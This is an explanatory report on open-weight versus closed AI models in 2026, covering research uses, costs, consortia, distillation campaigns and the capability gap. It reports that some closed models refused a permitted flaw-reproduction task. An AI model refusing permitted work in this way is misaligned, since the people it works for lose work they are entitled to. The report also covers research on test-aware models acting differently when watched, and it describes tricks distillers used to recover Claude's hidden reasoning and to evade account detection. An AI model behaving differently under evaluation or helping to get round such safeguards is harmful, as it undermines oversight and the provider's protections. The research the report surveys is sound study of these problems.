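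*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as flattery and a tendency to invent facts. The researchers measured how far training examples pointed along these directions, which let them predict which data would strengthen a trait before they trained on it. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, but they ran their experiments on Qwen and Llama, which are open-weight models, so outsiders can repeat the work.

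A third example is research on models that behave better when they recognise a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained an open-weight Nvidia model to behave differently during evaluations. They then changed its activations so that it acted as it would in ordinary use, even when the test was obvious. Someone who can only send the model text cannot make that change.

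Some safety research can be done without access to a model's weights. Researchers first reported the harmful effect of narrow fine-tuning mainly in GPT-4o, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but they needed weights to look for the mechanism. Closed developers can also study the internals of their own models, which are often more capable than any that outsiders can download. It is uncertain how well results from a 14-billion-parameter model apply to these more capable models.

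Downloadable weights also make it easier to check other people's work. A downloaded model stays the same, whereas a provider can alter or withdraw a closed one during an experiment. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers if the user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but a researcher using the service could not easily have told whether it had affected their results.

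Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can use open weights to test a developer's claims about bias or safety with the same tools an attacker would have. These audits reveal more about how a model behaves than about what it was trained on. For example, Cursor notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on one popular programming test after finding signs that leading models could recall the solutions. An auditor who has the training data can search it for the test questions, but one who has only the weights has to infer from the model's answers whether the questions were in that data. Repeating the training requires a fully open model such as Olmo 3.

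### Private use and local languages

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can analyse patient records without sending them to another company, and a ship or a remote clinic can use one without an internet connection. Tse and colleagues also mention computer security teams, which can examine an attack without sharing the details with an AI provider.

Small models make this practical for many people. In November 2026, Willison was running the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 on his laptop. The largest models are much more expensive to run. Just holding Kimi K3's weights takes twenty GPUs. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, the range Denain and Wu used, renting them would cost $30 to $60 an hour, or about $260,000 to $530,000 for a year of continuous use.

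Moonshot and most of the other companies that host Kimi K3 charge about $15 per million output tokens. Ignoring the charge for input, renting its own GPUs would be cheaper for an organisation only if it generated at least 2 million output tokens an hour, day and night. A small office would generate far fewer. It could use a hosted version instead, but it would then be sending its data to another company again.

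Closed models can also be cheaper for the user. Cursor reportedly estimated that a subscriber paying $200 a month for Anthropic's Claude Code could use about $5,000 of compute. Cursor is a competitor, and the estimate presumably describes a very heavy user, but a company that pays to run an open model would find such a subsidy hard to match. Lambert writes in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed models also tend to be more robust than open ones with similar test scores. He expects closed models to remain the better choice for people who constantly bring new problems, while open models spread in repetitive, automated work.

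For speakers of less common languages, the best available model may be one that somebody has adapted from downloaded weights. A commercial developer might not consider the market worth the effort. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has adapted Llama, Gemma and Qwen models for several Southeast Asian languages in its SEA-LION series. Fine-tuning still requires good text in the language, and it may not fully make up for a base model that was trained on very little of it.

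### Independence from suppliers

Cursor soon had another reason to value a model that nobody could withdraw. Two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models and proposed 12 November as the last day. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said that other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts, so it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI later extended the deadline without naming a new one, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

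Moonshot cannot cut off access to Kimi K2.5 in the same way, but it can decide which models to publish next and on what terms. Kimi K3's licence is stricter than Kimi K2's, and a company that stays with the older model will gradually fall behind. A company can also get some protection by using several closed suppliers. SpaceX's terminal-based coding tool, Grok Build, works with models from Anthropic and Google as well as open-weight ones.

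### Do open weights spread power?

Konwinski argues that a few private companies now decide who may work with the most advanced AI and what research they may do. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he thinks concentrated control is dangerous too. With open weights, universities, small companies and governments can study and adapt a strong model without anyone's permission.

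Some evidence suggests that participation has widened. According to Hugging Face (2026), industry's share of model development on its site fell from around 70% before 2022 to about 37% in 2025. But most of the other contributors adapt models rather than train large ones from scratch. Even US organisations derived most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that they released in the first seven months of 2026 from Chinese base models, though this count includes versions that had only been converted or adjusted for particular chips.

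Public weights therefore spread the ability to use and modify AI much more widely than the ability to create a new base model. A country that builds its public services on Qwen no longer needs an American company's permission to run them, but it still depends on Alibaba for the next version. Konwinski wants a shared, publicly supported alternative for researchers, but he concedes that even a well-funded one would have a smaller budget than the largest private labs.

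## Who would pay for a shared open model, and why is there none yet?

A shared frontier model would cost billions of dollars, and once its developer published the weights, companies that had paid nothing could use it as freely as those that had paid. Open-source software has the same free-rider problem, but volunteers can keep a software project going with little more than their time. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that training a model takes expensive hardware and energy too.

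### What would fifty members get for their money?

Suppose a frontier model costs $5 billion and is worth $500 million to each of 50 companies over the year before a better one replaces it. If the companies split the bill, each would pay $100 million, and the model would be worth $25 billion to them in total. But a company that stayed out while the others paid would get the same $500 million of value for free. If enough companies reason this way, nobody builds the model.

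An organiser could collect pledges and charge the members only if all 50 places fill up. Companies would then run no risk of paying for a model that never appears, but each would still prefer that someone else took the last place. Members therefore need something that outsiders don't get, such as early access. If the model's value is spread evenly over the year, the head start that repays a member is

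head start = member's payment ÷ value of the model per month

| Members | Payment each | Head start that repays it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $100 million | 2.4 months |
| 25 | $200 million | 4.8 months |
| 10 | $500 million | 12 months |

With 50 members, a delay of two and a half months before the public release would be enough. With ten, the delay would have to last the model's whole useful life, so the model would in effect be closed. A head start could be worth more than this if members used it to win customers from outsiders, though companies that want an open model for everyone might then object.

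Members could also get a say in the design. A company that plans to run the model on its own computers might want a smaller version, and one that sells to hospitals might want more medical data. This disadvantages outsiders less than a delay does, but 50 members would have to agree on one design, and each would have little influence over it.

### Lambert's case for a consortium

Lambert proposed such a group in April 2026 in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*. He had been talking to Percy Liang, a Stanford professor who leads Marin, a project that develops fully open models. Lambert concluded that a consortium is the only stable long-term way to fund open models near the frontier.

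Lambert expects the companies that now publish their best models to stop, because training is becoming more expensive and a leading model earns more as a paid product. He thinks investors will pressure Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.AI first. He also expects more businesses to rely on open weights and want a secure supply. Few could pay billions of dollars for their own model, but he thinks many would pay a tenth of the cost, or a fiftieth if the consortium worked well. In return, they would get early access and some control over decisions such as the model's size.

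Lambert also says his instinct is that the idea will fail. Training a good model takes focus and a clear idea of what it is for, and a consortium would be trying to serve every possible user. One reader replied that members would keep their best technical ideas to themselves and compete to add private improvements to the shared model. The private improvements don't seem a serious objection, since Cursor added its own to Kimi K2.5 and still saved a lot of work. The secrecy is a bigger problem, because the shared model would fall behind the members' own models.

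### Why labs don't already share one model

As Lambert explained, each lab fits its model to its own hardware, data and software, which all keep changing. For example, Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 models with NVFP4, its own format for storing numbers in four bits, according to Turing Post. The format saves memory and time on recent Nvidia chips, but a lab that uses another company's chips might have to convert the model and lose some of the benefit. Similarly, Mistral trained its latest large model on data in more than 160 languages, which suits a company that sells across Europe but is less useful to one that only wants a programming assistant.

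The pace of change also makes delays by a committee costly. In the example above, if arguments about the design delayed the model by three months, each member would lose $125 million of value, more than it paid to join.

Lambert still thinks sharing would be far more efficient and may become the only affordable way for open models to compete at the frontier. So he predicts that a consortium will form when money is tighter than it was in 2026.

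### Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition

The nearest thing to a consortium so far has one main funder. On 16 March, NVIDIA (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition with eight other companies. Nvidia and the French company Mistral would develop a base model together and train it on Nvidia's cloud service, and the other members would mostly help with post-training and testing. Nvidia promised to publish the model and build its Nemotron 4 models on it.

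| Founding member | What it offered |
|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Joint development of the base model |
| Cursor | Tests and requirements from real programming work |
| LangChain | Experience with agents that use tools and work on long tasks |
| Black Forest Labs | Expertise in images and video |
| Perplexity | Experience of building AI systems for a large public |
| Reflection AI | Work on dependable open models |
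| Sarvam | Speech and language AI for local cultures |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Collaboration on data |

By June the coalition also included Naver, H Company, Nous Research and Prime Intellect. Prime Intellect (2026) offered more than 2,500 practice environments for reinforcement learning and said it would publish everything it contributed under open licences. This could save other labs work, because such environments are expensive to build and, unlike a base model, can be reused when a better model is released.

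Nemotron 4, the main product, is late or at least slow. In August, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) reported that Nvidia employees expected the largest version to have at least a trillion parameters and thought it could be ready by late autumn. On 1 December, Nvidia announced that the first model in the family, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027. Super is smaller than Ultra in the Nemotron 3 series, so the largest Nemotron 4 may take longer still. Nvidia has released other models in the meantime, including Nemotron 3 Ultra and two listed in Briski's *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (2026), Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Bolt.

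Members of the coalition still train their own models, as the founding announcement said they would. Reflection released a model called Beam in October, Thinking Machines has its Inkling models, and Cursor is training a large model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Mistral trained the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia GPUs in its own data centres and published the weights at the end of October. At least half of the founding members are therefore still paying for work that a shared base model could replace.

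Large 4 also gives an idea of what a cheaper shared model might cost. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that training took roughly two months, which comes to about 5.5 million GPU-hours, or $27 million at an assumed price of $5 an hour. If final runs are 10% to 20% of the total, as at OpenAI and for Olmo 3, all the computing behind the model would have cost somewhere between $140 million and $270 million. This very rough estimate leaves out salaries and the reinforcement learning that Mistral was still doing when it launched the preview. Split between 50 companies, it would be only $3 million to $5 million each. A consortium could probably afford such a model, but it would have trouble finding members willing to pay for one when Mistral gives one away.

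### What governments have paid for

A government can avoid the free-rider problem by taxing everyone who might benefit. The main American project is at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded the institute $152 million in 2025 to build open AI for science, and the first new computers came online in May 2026. Slightly more than half of the money, $77 million, came from Nvidia rather than the government.

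| Budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| National Science Foundation's share of the Ai2 project | $75 million |
| Nvidia's share of the Ai2 project | $77 million |
| Nvidia's July 2026 investment in the AI company Safe Superintelligence | $5 billion |
| OpenAI's research compute in 2025 | about $9 billion |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion |
| OpenAI's commitments for compute of all kinds in 2026 | about $50 billion |

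Anthropic spent the equivalent of the whole Ai2 award about every day and a half. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) mentions Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence, which was 65 times its contribution to Ai2. However, Nvidia gets a stake in Safe Superintelligence and hopes to keep it as a customer.

Ai2 argues that open research gets more value from each GPU-hour because other labs can build on it. That is a good reason to fund it, but the saving would have to be enormous to make up for such a difference in budget. Ai2's models are much smaller than those at the frontier.

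European public projects are also small by comparison. Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model with up to 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. The European Union's OpenEuroLLM project, which began the same year, has a budget of about €37 million. Both prioritise Europe's languages and openness about training data over matching the leading labs. Singapore's SEA-LION programme has spent less on pretraining by adapting models that companies had published.

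China may be paying for more than any of these. Artzi thinks Chinese industrial policy, including subsidies, probably contributed to the rise of the country's open-model labs. He also warns that outsiders can't easily tell how independent the labs are or how much state support they receive. If he is right, Chinese taxpayers already pay for part of the cost of the models the rest of the world downloads, and the supply depends on the Chinese government continuing to find this support useful.

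### Why companies publish weights at all

The companies that publish large models today cover the cost themselves because they expect to earn the money back in other ways. Lambert is sceptical, writing in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models and that most do it out of "hope, principle, or generosity".

His clear exception is Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model. If it kept 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales, a $5 billion model would pay for itself once it brought in $10 billion of extra orders. By training a model, Nvidia also learns what its customers will need from future chips. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by developing their own chips, so Nvidia would like many smaller customers who can't do that.

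But Nvidia's interest could change. Lambert suggests that Nemotron might become good enough to annoy Nvidia's largest customers, or that those customers' own chips might cut the profits that fund Nemotron. He also thinks Nvidia might keep the weights and the chips for itself if it came close to building a superintelligent system.

Cloud companies have a similar motive, since they can host a free model and charge people to use it. The Ergo and Kimi K3 licences partly address free riding, because their rules for larger hosting companies help the developers keep some of that income.

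Publishing a good model is also a quick way for a young company to become known. It can win users without a sales force, and Lambert observes that many AI companies have raised a lot of money after achieving less. Some of those users become paying customers. Moonshot and Z.AI both sell popular programming subscriptions, even though anyone can download their models, because most people would rather pay a small fee than set up the hardware.

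Mistral sells protection against losing access. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is aiming at businesses worried about being cut off from closed AI. Security teams are an obvious market, because a customer with the weights can decide for itself which tasks to allow. On a test that requires a model to reproduce a software flaw and then fix it, Mistral reports a score of 82% for Large 4, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task.

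The last common motive is to weaken a rival. A company gains when a product that people use alongside its own becomes cheaper. Google gave away the Android operating system and the Chrome browser partly so that no other company could control people's access to its search engine. It kept the code for search and advertising, which made its money. Meta could apply the same reasoning to Llama, because it earned its money from advertising. Cheap models would cost it little and would hurt companies that sold models.

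### Why Meta and Alibaba have held models back

This reasoning worked better for Meta when a leading model cost millions of dollars than it does now that one costs billions. Lambert says Meta has shifted its focus away from Llama. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety as a reason to be careful about which models to open, but cost and competition were also reasons for caution. Even so, by December 2026 Meta had published an open-weight model, Muse Spark Open.

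Alibaba has usually published its smaller models and kept its largest closed. In September 2025, for example, it offered Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, only as a service. This makes sense for a company with a cloud business, because the small models attract developers, who can pay for the large one if they need more. Google and OpenAI do much the same with Gemma and gpt-oss. Alibaba still publishes widely used models, such as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8, although Lambert reports that important members of the Qwen team have left.

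Lambert expects this division to become normal, with many companies publishing small models and fewer and fewer publishing anything near the frontier. But in the second half of 2026, Moonshot, Mistral and Amazon all published models with at least a trillion parameters. Lambert could still be right, since he said the change would take years, and Moonshot and Amazon have already begun to charge larger resellers. These releases help explain why there is no consortium, because while several companies are giving away large models for reasons of their own, their users have little reason to pay for another.

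### The open letter of July 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July made these interests public. American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, and on 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter against restrictions. More than 270 organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) by 3 August.

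The signatories argued that open weights let small companies and universities build on advanced models, keep prices down and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accepted that a developer loses control of a model after publishing it, but thought that defenders against cyberattacks needed strong models too. They asked the government to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests. They neither asked the government to fund a shared model nor offered to fund one themselves. If 270 signatories split the cost of a $5 billion model equally, each would pay about $18.5 million, which Amazon could easily afford but many of the start-ups on the list could not.

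Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its position. This fits Nvidia and Replit, which builds programming tools on other companies' models and whose president told Forlini that Chinese models could push prices down. Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models, also signed, as did Lambert's company, Interconnects AI. Artzi includes academics like himself, who need open models for their research.

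Google and OpenAI fit less well because they signed even though they sell mostly closed models. Forlini thinks OpenAI may have been more worried about the government deciding which models a company could offer, as it had with Anthropic's Fable in June.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its critics attribute this to money, and The Next Web quotes one who said that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days after the letter in a statement the company published. He said Anthropic had never asked for a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would shield his company from competition but would not stop criminals from using them. He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, citing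 biology, where an attack could be much faster than the defence.

Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. The first two would also slow some of Anthropic's competitors, so his position is not free of self-interest either. But he rejected the measure that would have protected Anthropic most directly, so his position is hard to explain by money alone.

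## Can closed labs stop others from distilling their models?

American AI companies had been complaining about large-scale distillation for months when Amodei asked for action against it. They say that Chinese labs have trained on the outputs of closed models in breach of the terms of service, and they call this a "distillation attack". The companies have made it harder, but nobody has yet shown how to prevent it with a model sold to the public.

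### What the companies have disclosed

In a memo to the US House committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs with "new, obfuscated methods", according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that, according to OpenAI, DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and sent requests through intermediaries that hid their origin. The same month, Google reported that attempts to extract Gemini's abilities had increased over the past year.

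Anthropic has given the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which the company attributes to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese labs and reports much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
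|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Z.AI | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

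Some of the increase may reflect better detection. A programming agent can also send dozens of requests to finish one task, so counting exchanges is not the same as counting training examples. Alibaba used some of its access for ordinary engineering, such as building practice environments for reinforcement learning.

The labs mostly wanted Claude's reasoning and its skill at programming and using tools. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer by adding the same instruction to each request, and Anthropic says the results helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

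Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers for training. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using Kimi. One was an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company who sent internal code and working login details.

### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says some of the details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check these claims because Anthropic holds the records.

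DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations. DeepSeek had earlier denied deliberately using text from OpenAI's models, but its denial covered only pretraining, not post-training, where distillation is most useful.

The US government has backed the companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun of distilling American models, and say the Chinese government probably knew.

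Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and more than six months after R1. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence lets anyone distil it. These mistakes don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

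### Finding the accounts

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so customers there go through resellers known as "transfer stations". *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes an industry that supplies these resellers with accounts, foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents. If a provider demands a live identity check, agents may travel to a poor country and pay someone to take it. Most buyers are not AI labs. They include students, professors and programmers, who pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price.

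Resellers can charge so little partly because they share one subscription among several customers and sell records of those customers' conversations to AI labs. SenseTime bought such records, so it could train on Claude's answers without sending the requests itself. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company.

High prices are not much of a barrier either. Suppose each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens, about the average length of the examples DeepSeek used to train the R1 students. At $25 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.6, the text would cost about $19 million, ignoring the charge for input. With the resellers' discounts, it would cost between $2 million and $6 million. Z.AI, a much smaller company than Alibaba, spent $216 million on research compute in a year.

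Individual accounts also don't have to do anything unusual. Moonshot spread its 300,000 relayed requests over 5,380 accounts, which is about six requests per account per day. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt. This can find large campaigns, but it has not ended them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

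Defending against distillation means more identity checks and less privacy for ordinary customers, since the provider has to examine traffic to find suspicious patterns. Some customers will also lose access by mistake. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, warned in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate use as well.

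### Hiding the reasoning and spoiling the answers

A student model learns more from a worked solution than from a bare answer, so closed labs try to hide their models' full reasoning. Claude gives customers a summary, along with a coded reference that lets Anthropic's servers find the original later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Nearly all failed, but the lab used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

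With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API customers from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Attackers often make such changes to expose the reasoning, but honest developers may also make them to shorten a long conversation or add a tool halfway through. Users who see only a summary of the reasoning also have less information for checking how the model reached its answer.

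The three agencies recommend going further by subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make those answers less useful as training data. Their advisory warns that Chinese labs already test the quality of the outputs they collect to detect such countermeasures. A wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic's short-lived policy of silently worsening answers for apparent competitors drew criticism for this reason. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published measurements of how much altered answers would harm a student model.

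### Sharing information and withholding models

Labs that distil closed models often use several at once, so each provider sees only part of a campaign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information about these campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This has little effect on customers, though someone banned by one company by mistake could find it harder to open an account with another. Toner said companies' lawyers advise them to limit the exchange in case it breaks competition law, and she asked the Justice Department to clarify what the law allows.

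The most effective defence is to withhold the model, but that also keeps ordinary customers from using it. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is available to the general public. Uren similarly argues that the export controls that took Fable off the market in June probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they stopped nearly everyone from using the model.

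Strong safeguards on a public model can also help, at least for particular abilities. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Z.AI tried to distil Fable's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable's cyber safeguards made the results poor, and Z.AI gave up. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. One company's safeguards can therefore simply push distillers to its own older models or to another company's.

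### Does distillation explain the strength of Chinese models?

Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid progress of the three labs it had named depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The three agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". But Toner told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese labs keep up. She thought several other factors mattered at least as much, including original research by Chinese scientists. She pointed out that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't copy a whole model.

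The quantities mostly support Toner. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nearly 200 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for the R1 students. At 5,000 tokens each, they would come to about 750 billion tokens, which is a very large amount for post-training but only about 4% of the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen2.5, so Alibaba still had to build its own base models. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number used for the R1 students, too few to account for much of a frontier model.

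The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The figure is misleading, but probably more because it covers only the final training run.

One of Lambert's two objections is to the word "distillation". In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he describes most of today's distillation as training on synthetic data, a routine part of post-training. In a 2026 post, he complained that the labs use the name of this general technique for the narrower problem of people getting around the restrictions on a paid service. *The Distillation Panic* (2026), a summary of another of his essays, says he worries that this confusion is driving measures aimed at American companies that build on Chinese models.

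Lambert's other objection is that labs need closed teachers less and less. His *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* observes that the best open-weight models are now good teachers too, and may be easier to distil from. American labs already use them. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5 in the first stage of fine-tuning Inkling.

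Lambert is right to separate the technique from how labs get access. But calling the dispute a matter of access terms understates what Anthropic describes, which includes stolen credit cards and the transfer of customers' private data without their consent.

Others also doubt that Chinese progress would stop without American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that text from frontier models is an excellent way to give a new model its first reasoning skills but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs most, since large technology companies have plenty of their own data. But Alibaba, one of those large companies, ran the biggest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured, so even a company with other sources of data evidently finds Claude's outputs useful.

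In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman call for sanctions on the labs that distill American models but concede that the size of the benefit from distillation is "unclear and disputed". Another model's outputs can interact badly with a lab's existing training and don't always improve the resulting model. Anthropic says its experiments found a significant benefit from fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but it gave no figures. It could settle much of the argument by publishing them, ideally with a comparison of models trained on Claude's outputs and models trained on the best open-weight model's outputs.

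### Is unauthorised distillation illegal?

The American companies' terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, so distilling their models this way breaks a contract. A contract is of limited use against a company in China that signed up under false names. Copyright does not help much either, since American law protects only works with a human author.

Trade-secret law might apply, but the provider sells the outputs to anyone who pays, which makes it hard to call them secret. Toner suggested a narrower argument: a lab that uses distillation to recreate a competitor's training data may be acquiring a trade secret by improper means. A Just Security article suggests the federal law against unauthorised computer access may fit better, because the labs used fraudulent accounts to get past restrictions. Prosecutors would still have trouble enforcing either law against people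 in China.

Closed labs' terms of service restrict law-abiding companies more than others. Sequoia Capital points out that an American start-up may legally train on Kimi's outputs but not on those of GPT or Claude. If Kimi was distilled from Claude, the start-up can still benefit from Claude's abilities, but only through a Chinese model.

### What the US government has done

In an April 2026 memo on the issue, the White House promised to share information, help develop good practice and "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren called this underwhelming. According to a Reuters report he cites, the government planned in June to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, but held back to avoid worsening relations with China. American exporters need a licence to supply companies on that list.

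Just Security wants the US government to put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, and then impose financial sanctions if they don't stop. Z.AI's case suggests that listing alone would achieve little. The government listed it in January 2025, and Anthropic was still detecting millions of its exchanges in the summer of 2026. Sanctions could do more harm to companies with business abroad, such as Alibaba, but China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

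Congress has considered at least two bills. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act had not passed by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged lawmakers to adopt it. The newer and milder AI Cyber Defense Act would have the national standards agency, NIST, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the normal sharing of open models, which would address part of Lambert's complaint. Each bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

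### Did the American labs do the same?

Many people find it hard to sympathise with companies that trained their models on other people's work. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's February report by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Authors had accused Anthropic of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company settled their lawsuit in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Media organisations and artists are still suing several American AI companies.

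Just Security replies that the Chinese labs used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that authors can take an American company to court. It also argues that, whether or not the American companies behaved well, the government has its own reason to act, which is to keep advanced AI out of the Chinese military.

The companies have a much stronger case against the fake accounts and stolen cards than against the training itself. Authors got paid by going to court, and Anthropic is unlikely to get anything from DeepSeek that way. That is a real difference in what the victims can do afterwards, but it doesn't explain why a lab should be free to learn from a novelist's books without permission while nobody may learn from the lab's model.

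## How far behind closed models are open-weight models?

On most general tests in 2026, the best open-weight models did about as well as the best closed models had done three to six months earlier. On unfamiliar tests they were often further behind. Estimates of the gap vary partly because researchers use different tests and partly because they count the months differently.

### How to count the months

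To calculate the gap on a given day, take the best open-weight model's score and find the first closed model that scored at least as high:

gap = date of the comparison − release date of that closed model

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, using an index from Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June, 177 days before 3 December.

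A gap measured on the day of a release is therefore as small as it will get for that model.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Gap on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

Closed models also improve in jumps, so a small difference in score can add months to an open-weight model's lag. Ergo scored only 14 points lower than K3.1 Pro but was 84 days further behind.

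This method measures past gaps, so it can't show how long open-weight models will take to catch up with today's best closed model, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* On 3 December, the best closed model was Fable 5.2, with 368 points. We will know how long catching up takes only when an open-weight model matches that score.

### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI averages the gap over many days, so the result doesn't depend on one conveniently chosen date. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the gap had averaged three months since January 2023. When it repeated the analysis for January to May 2026, the average was four months.

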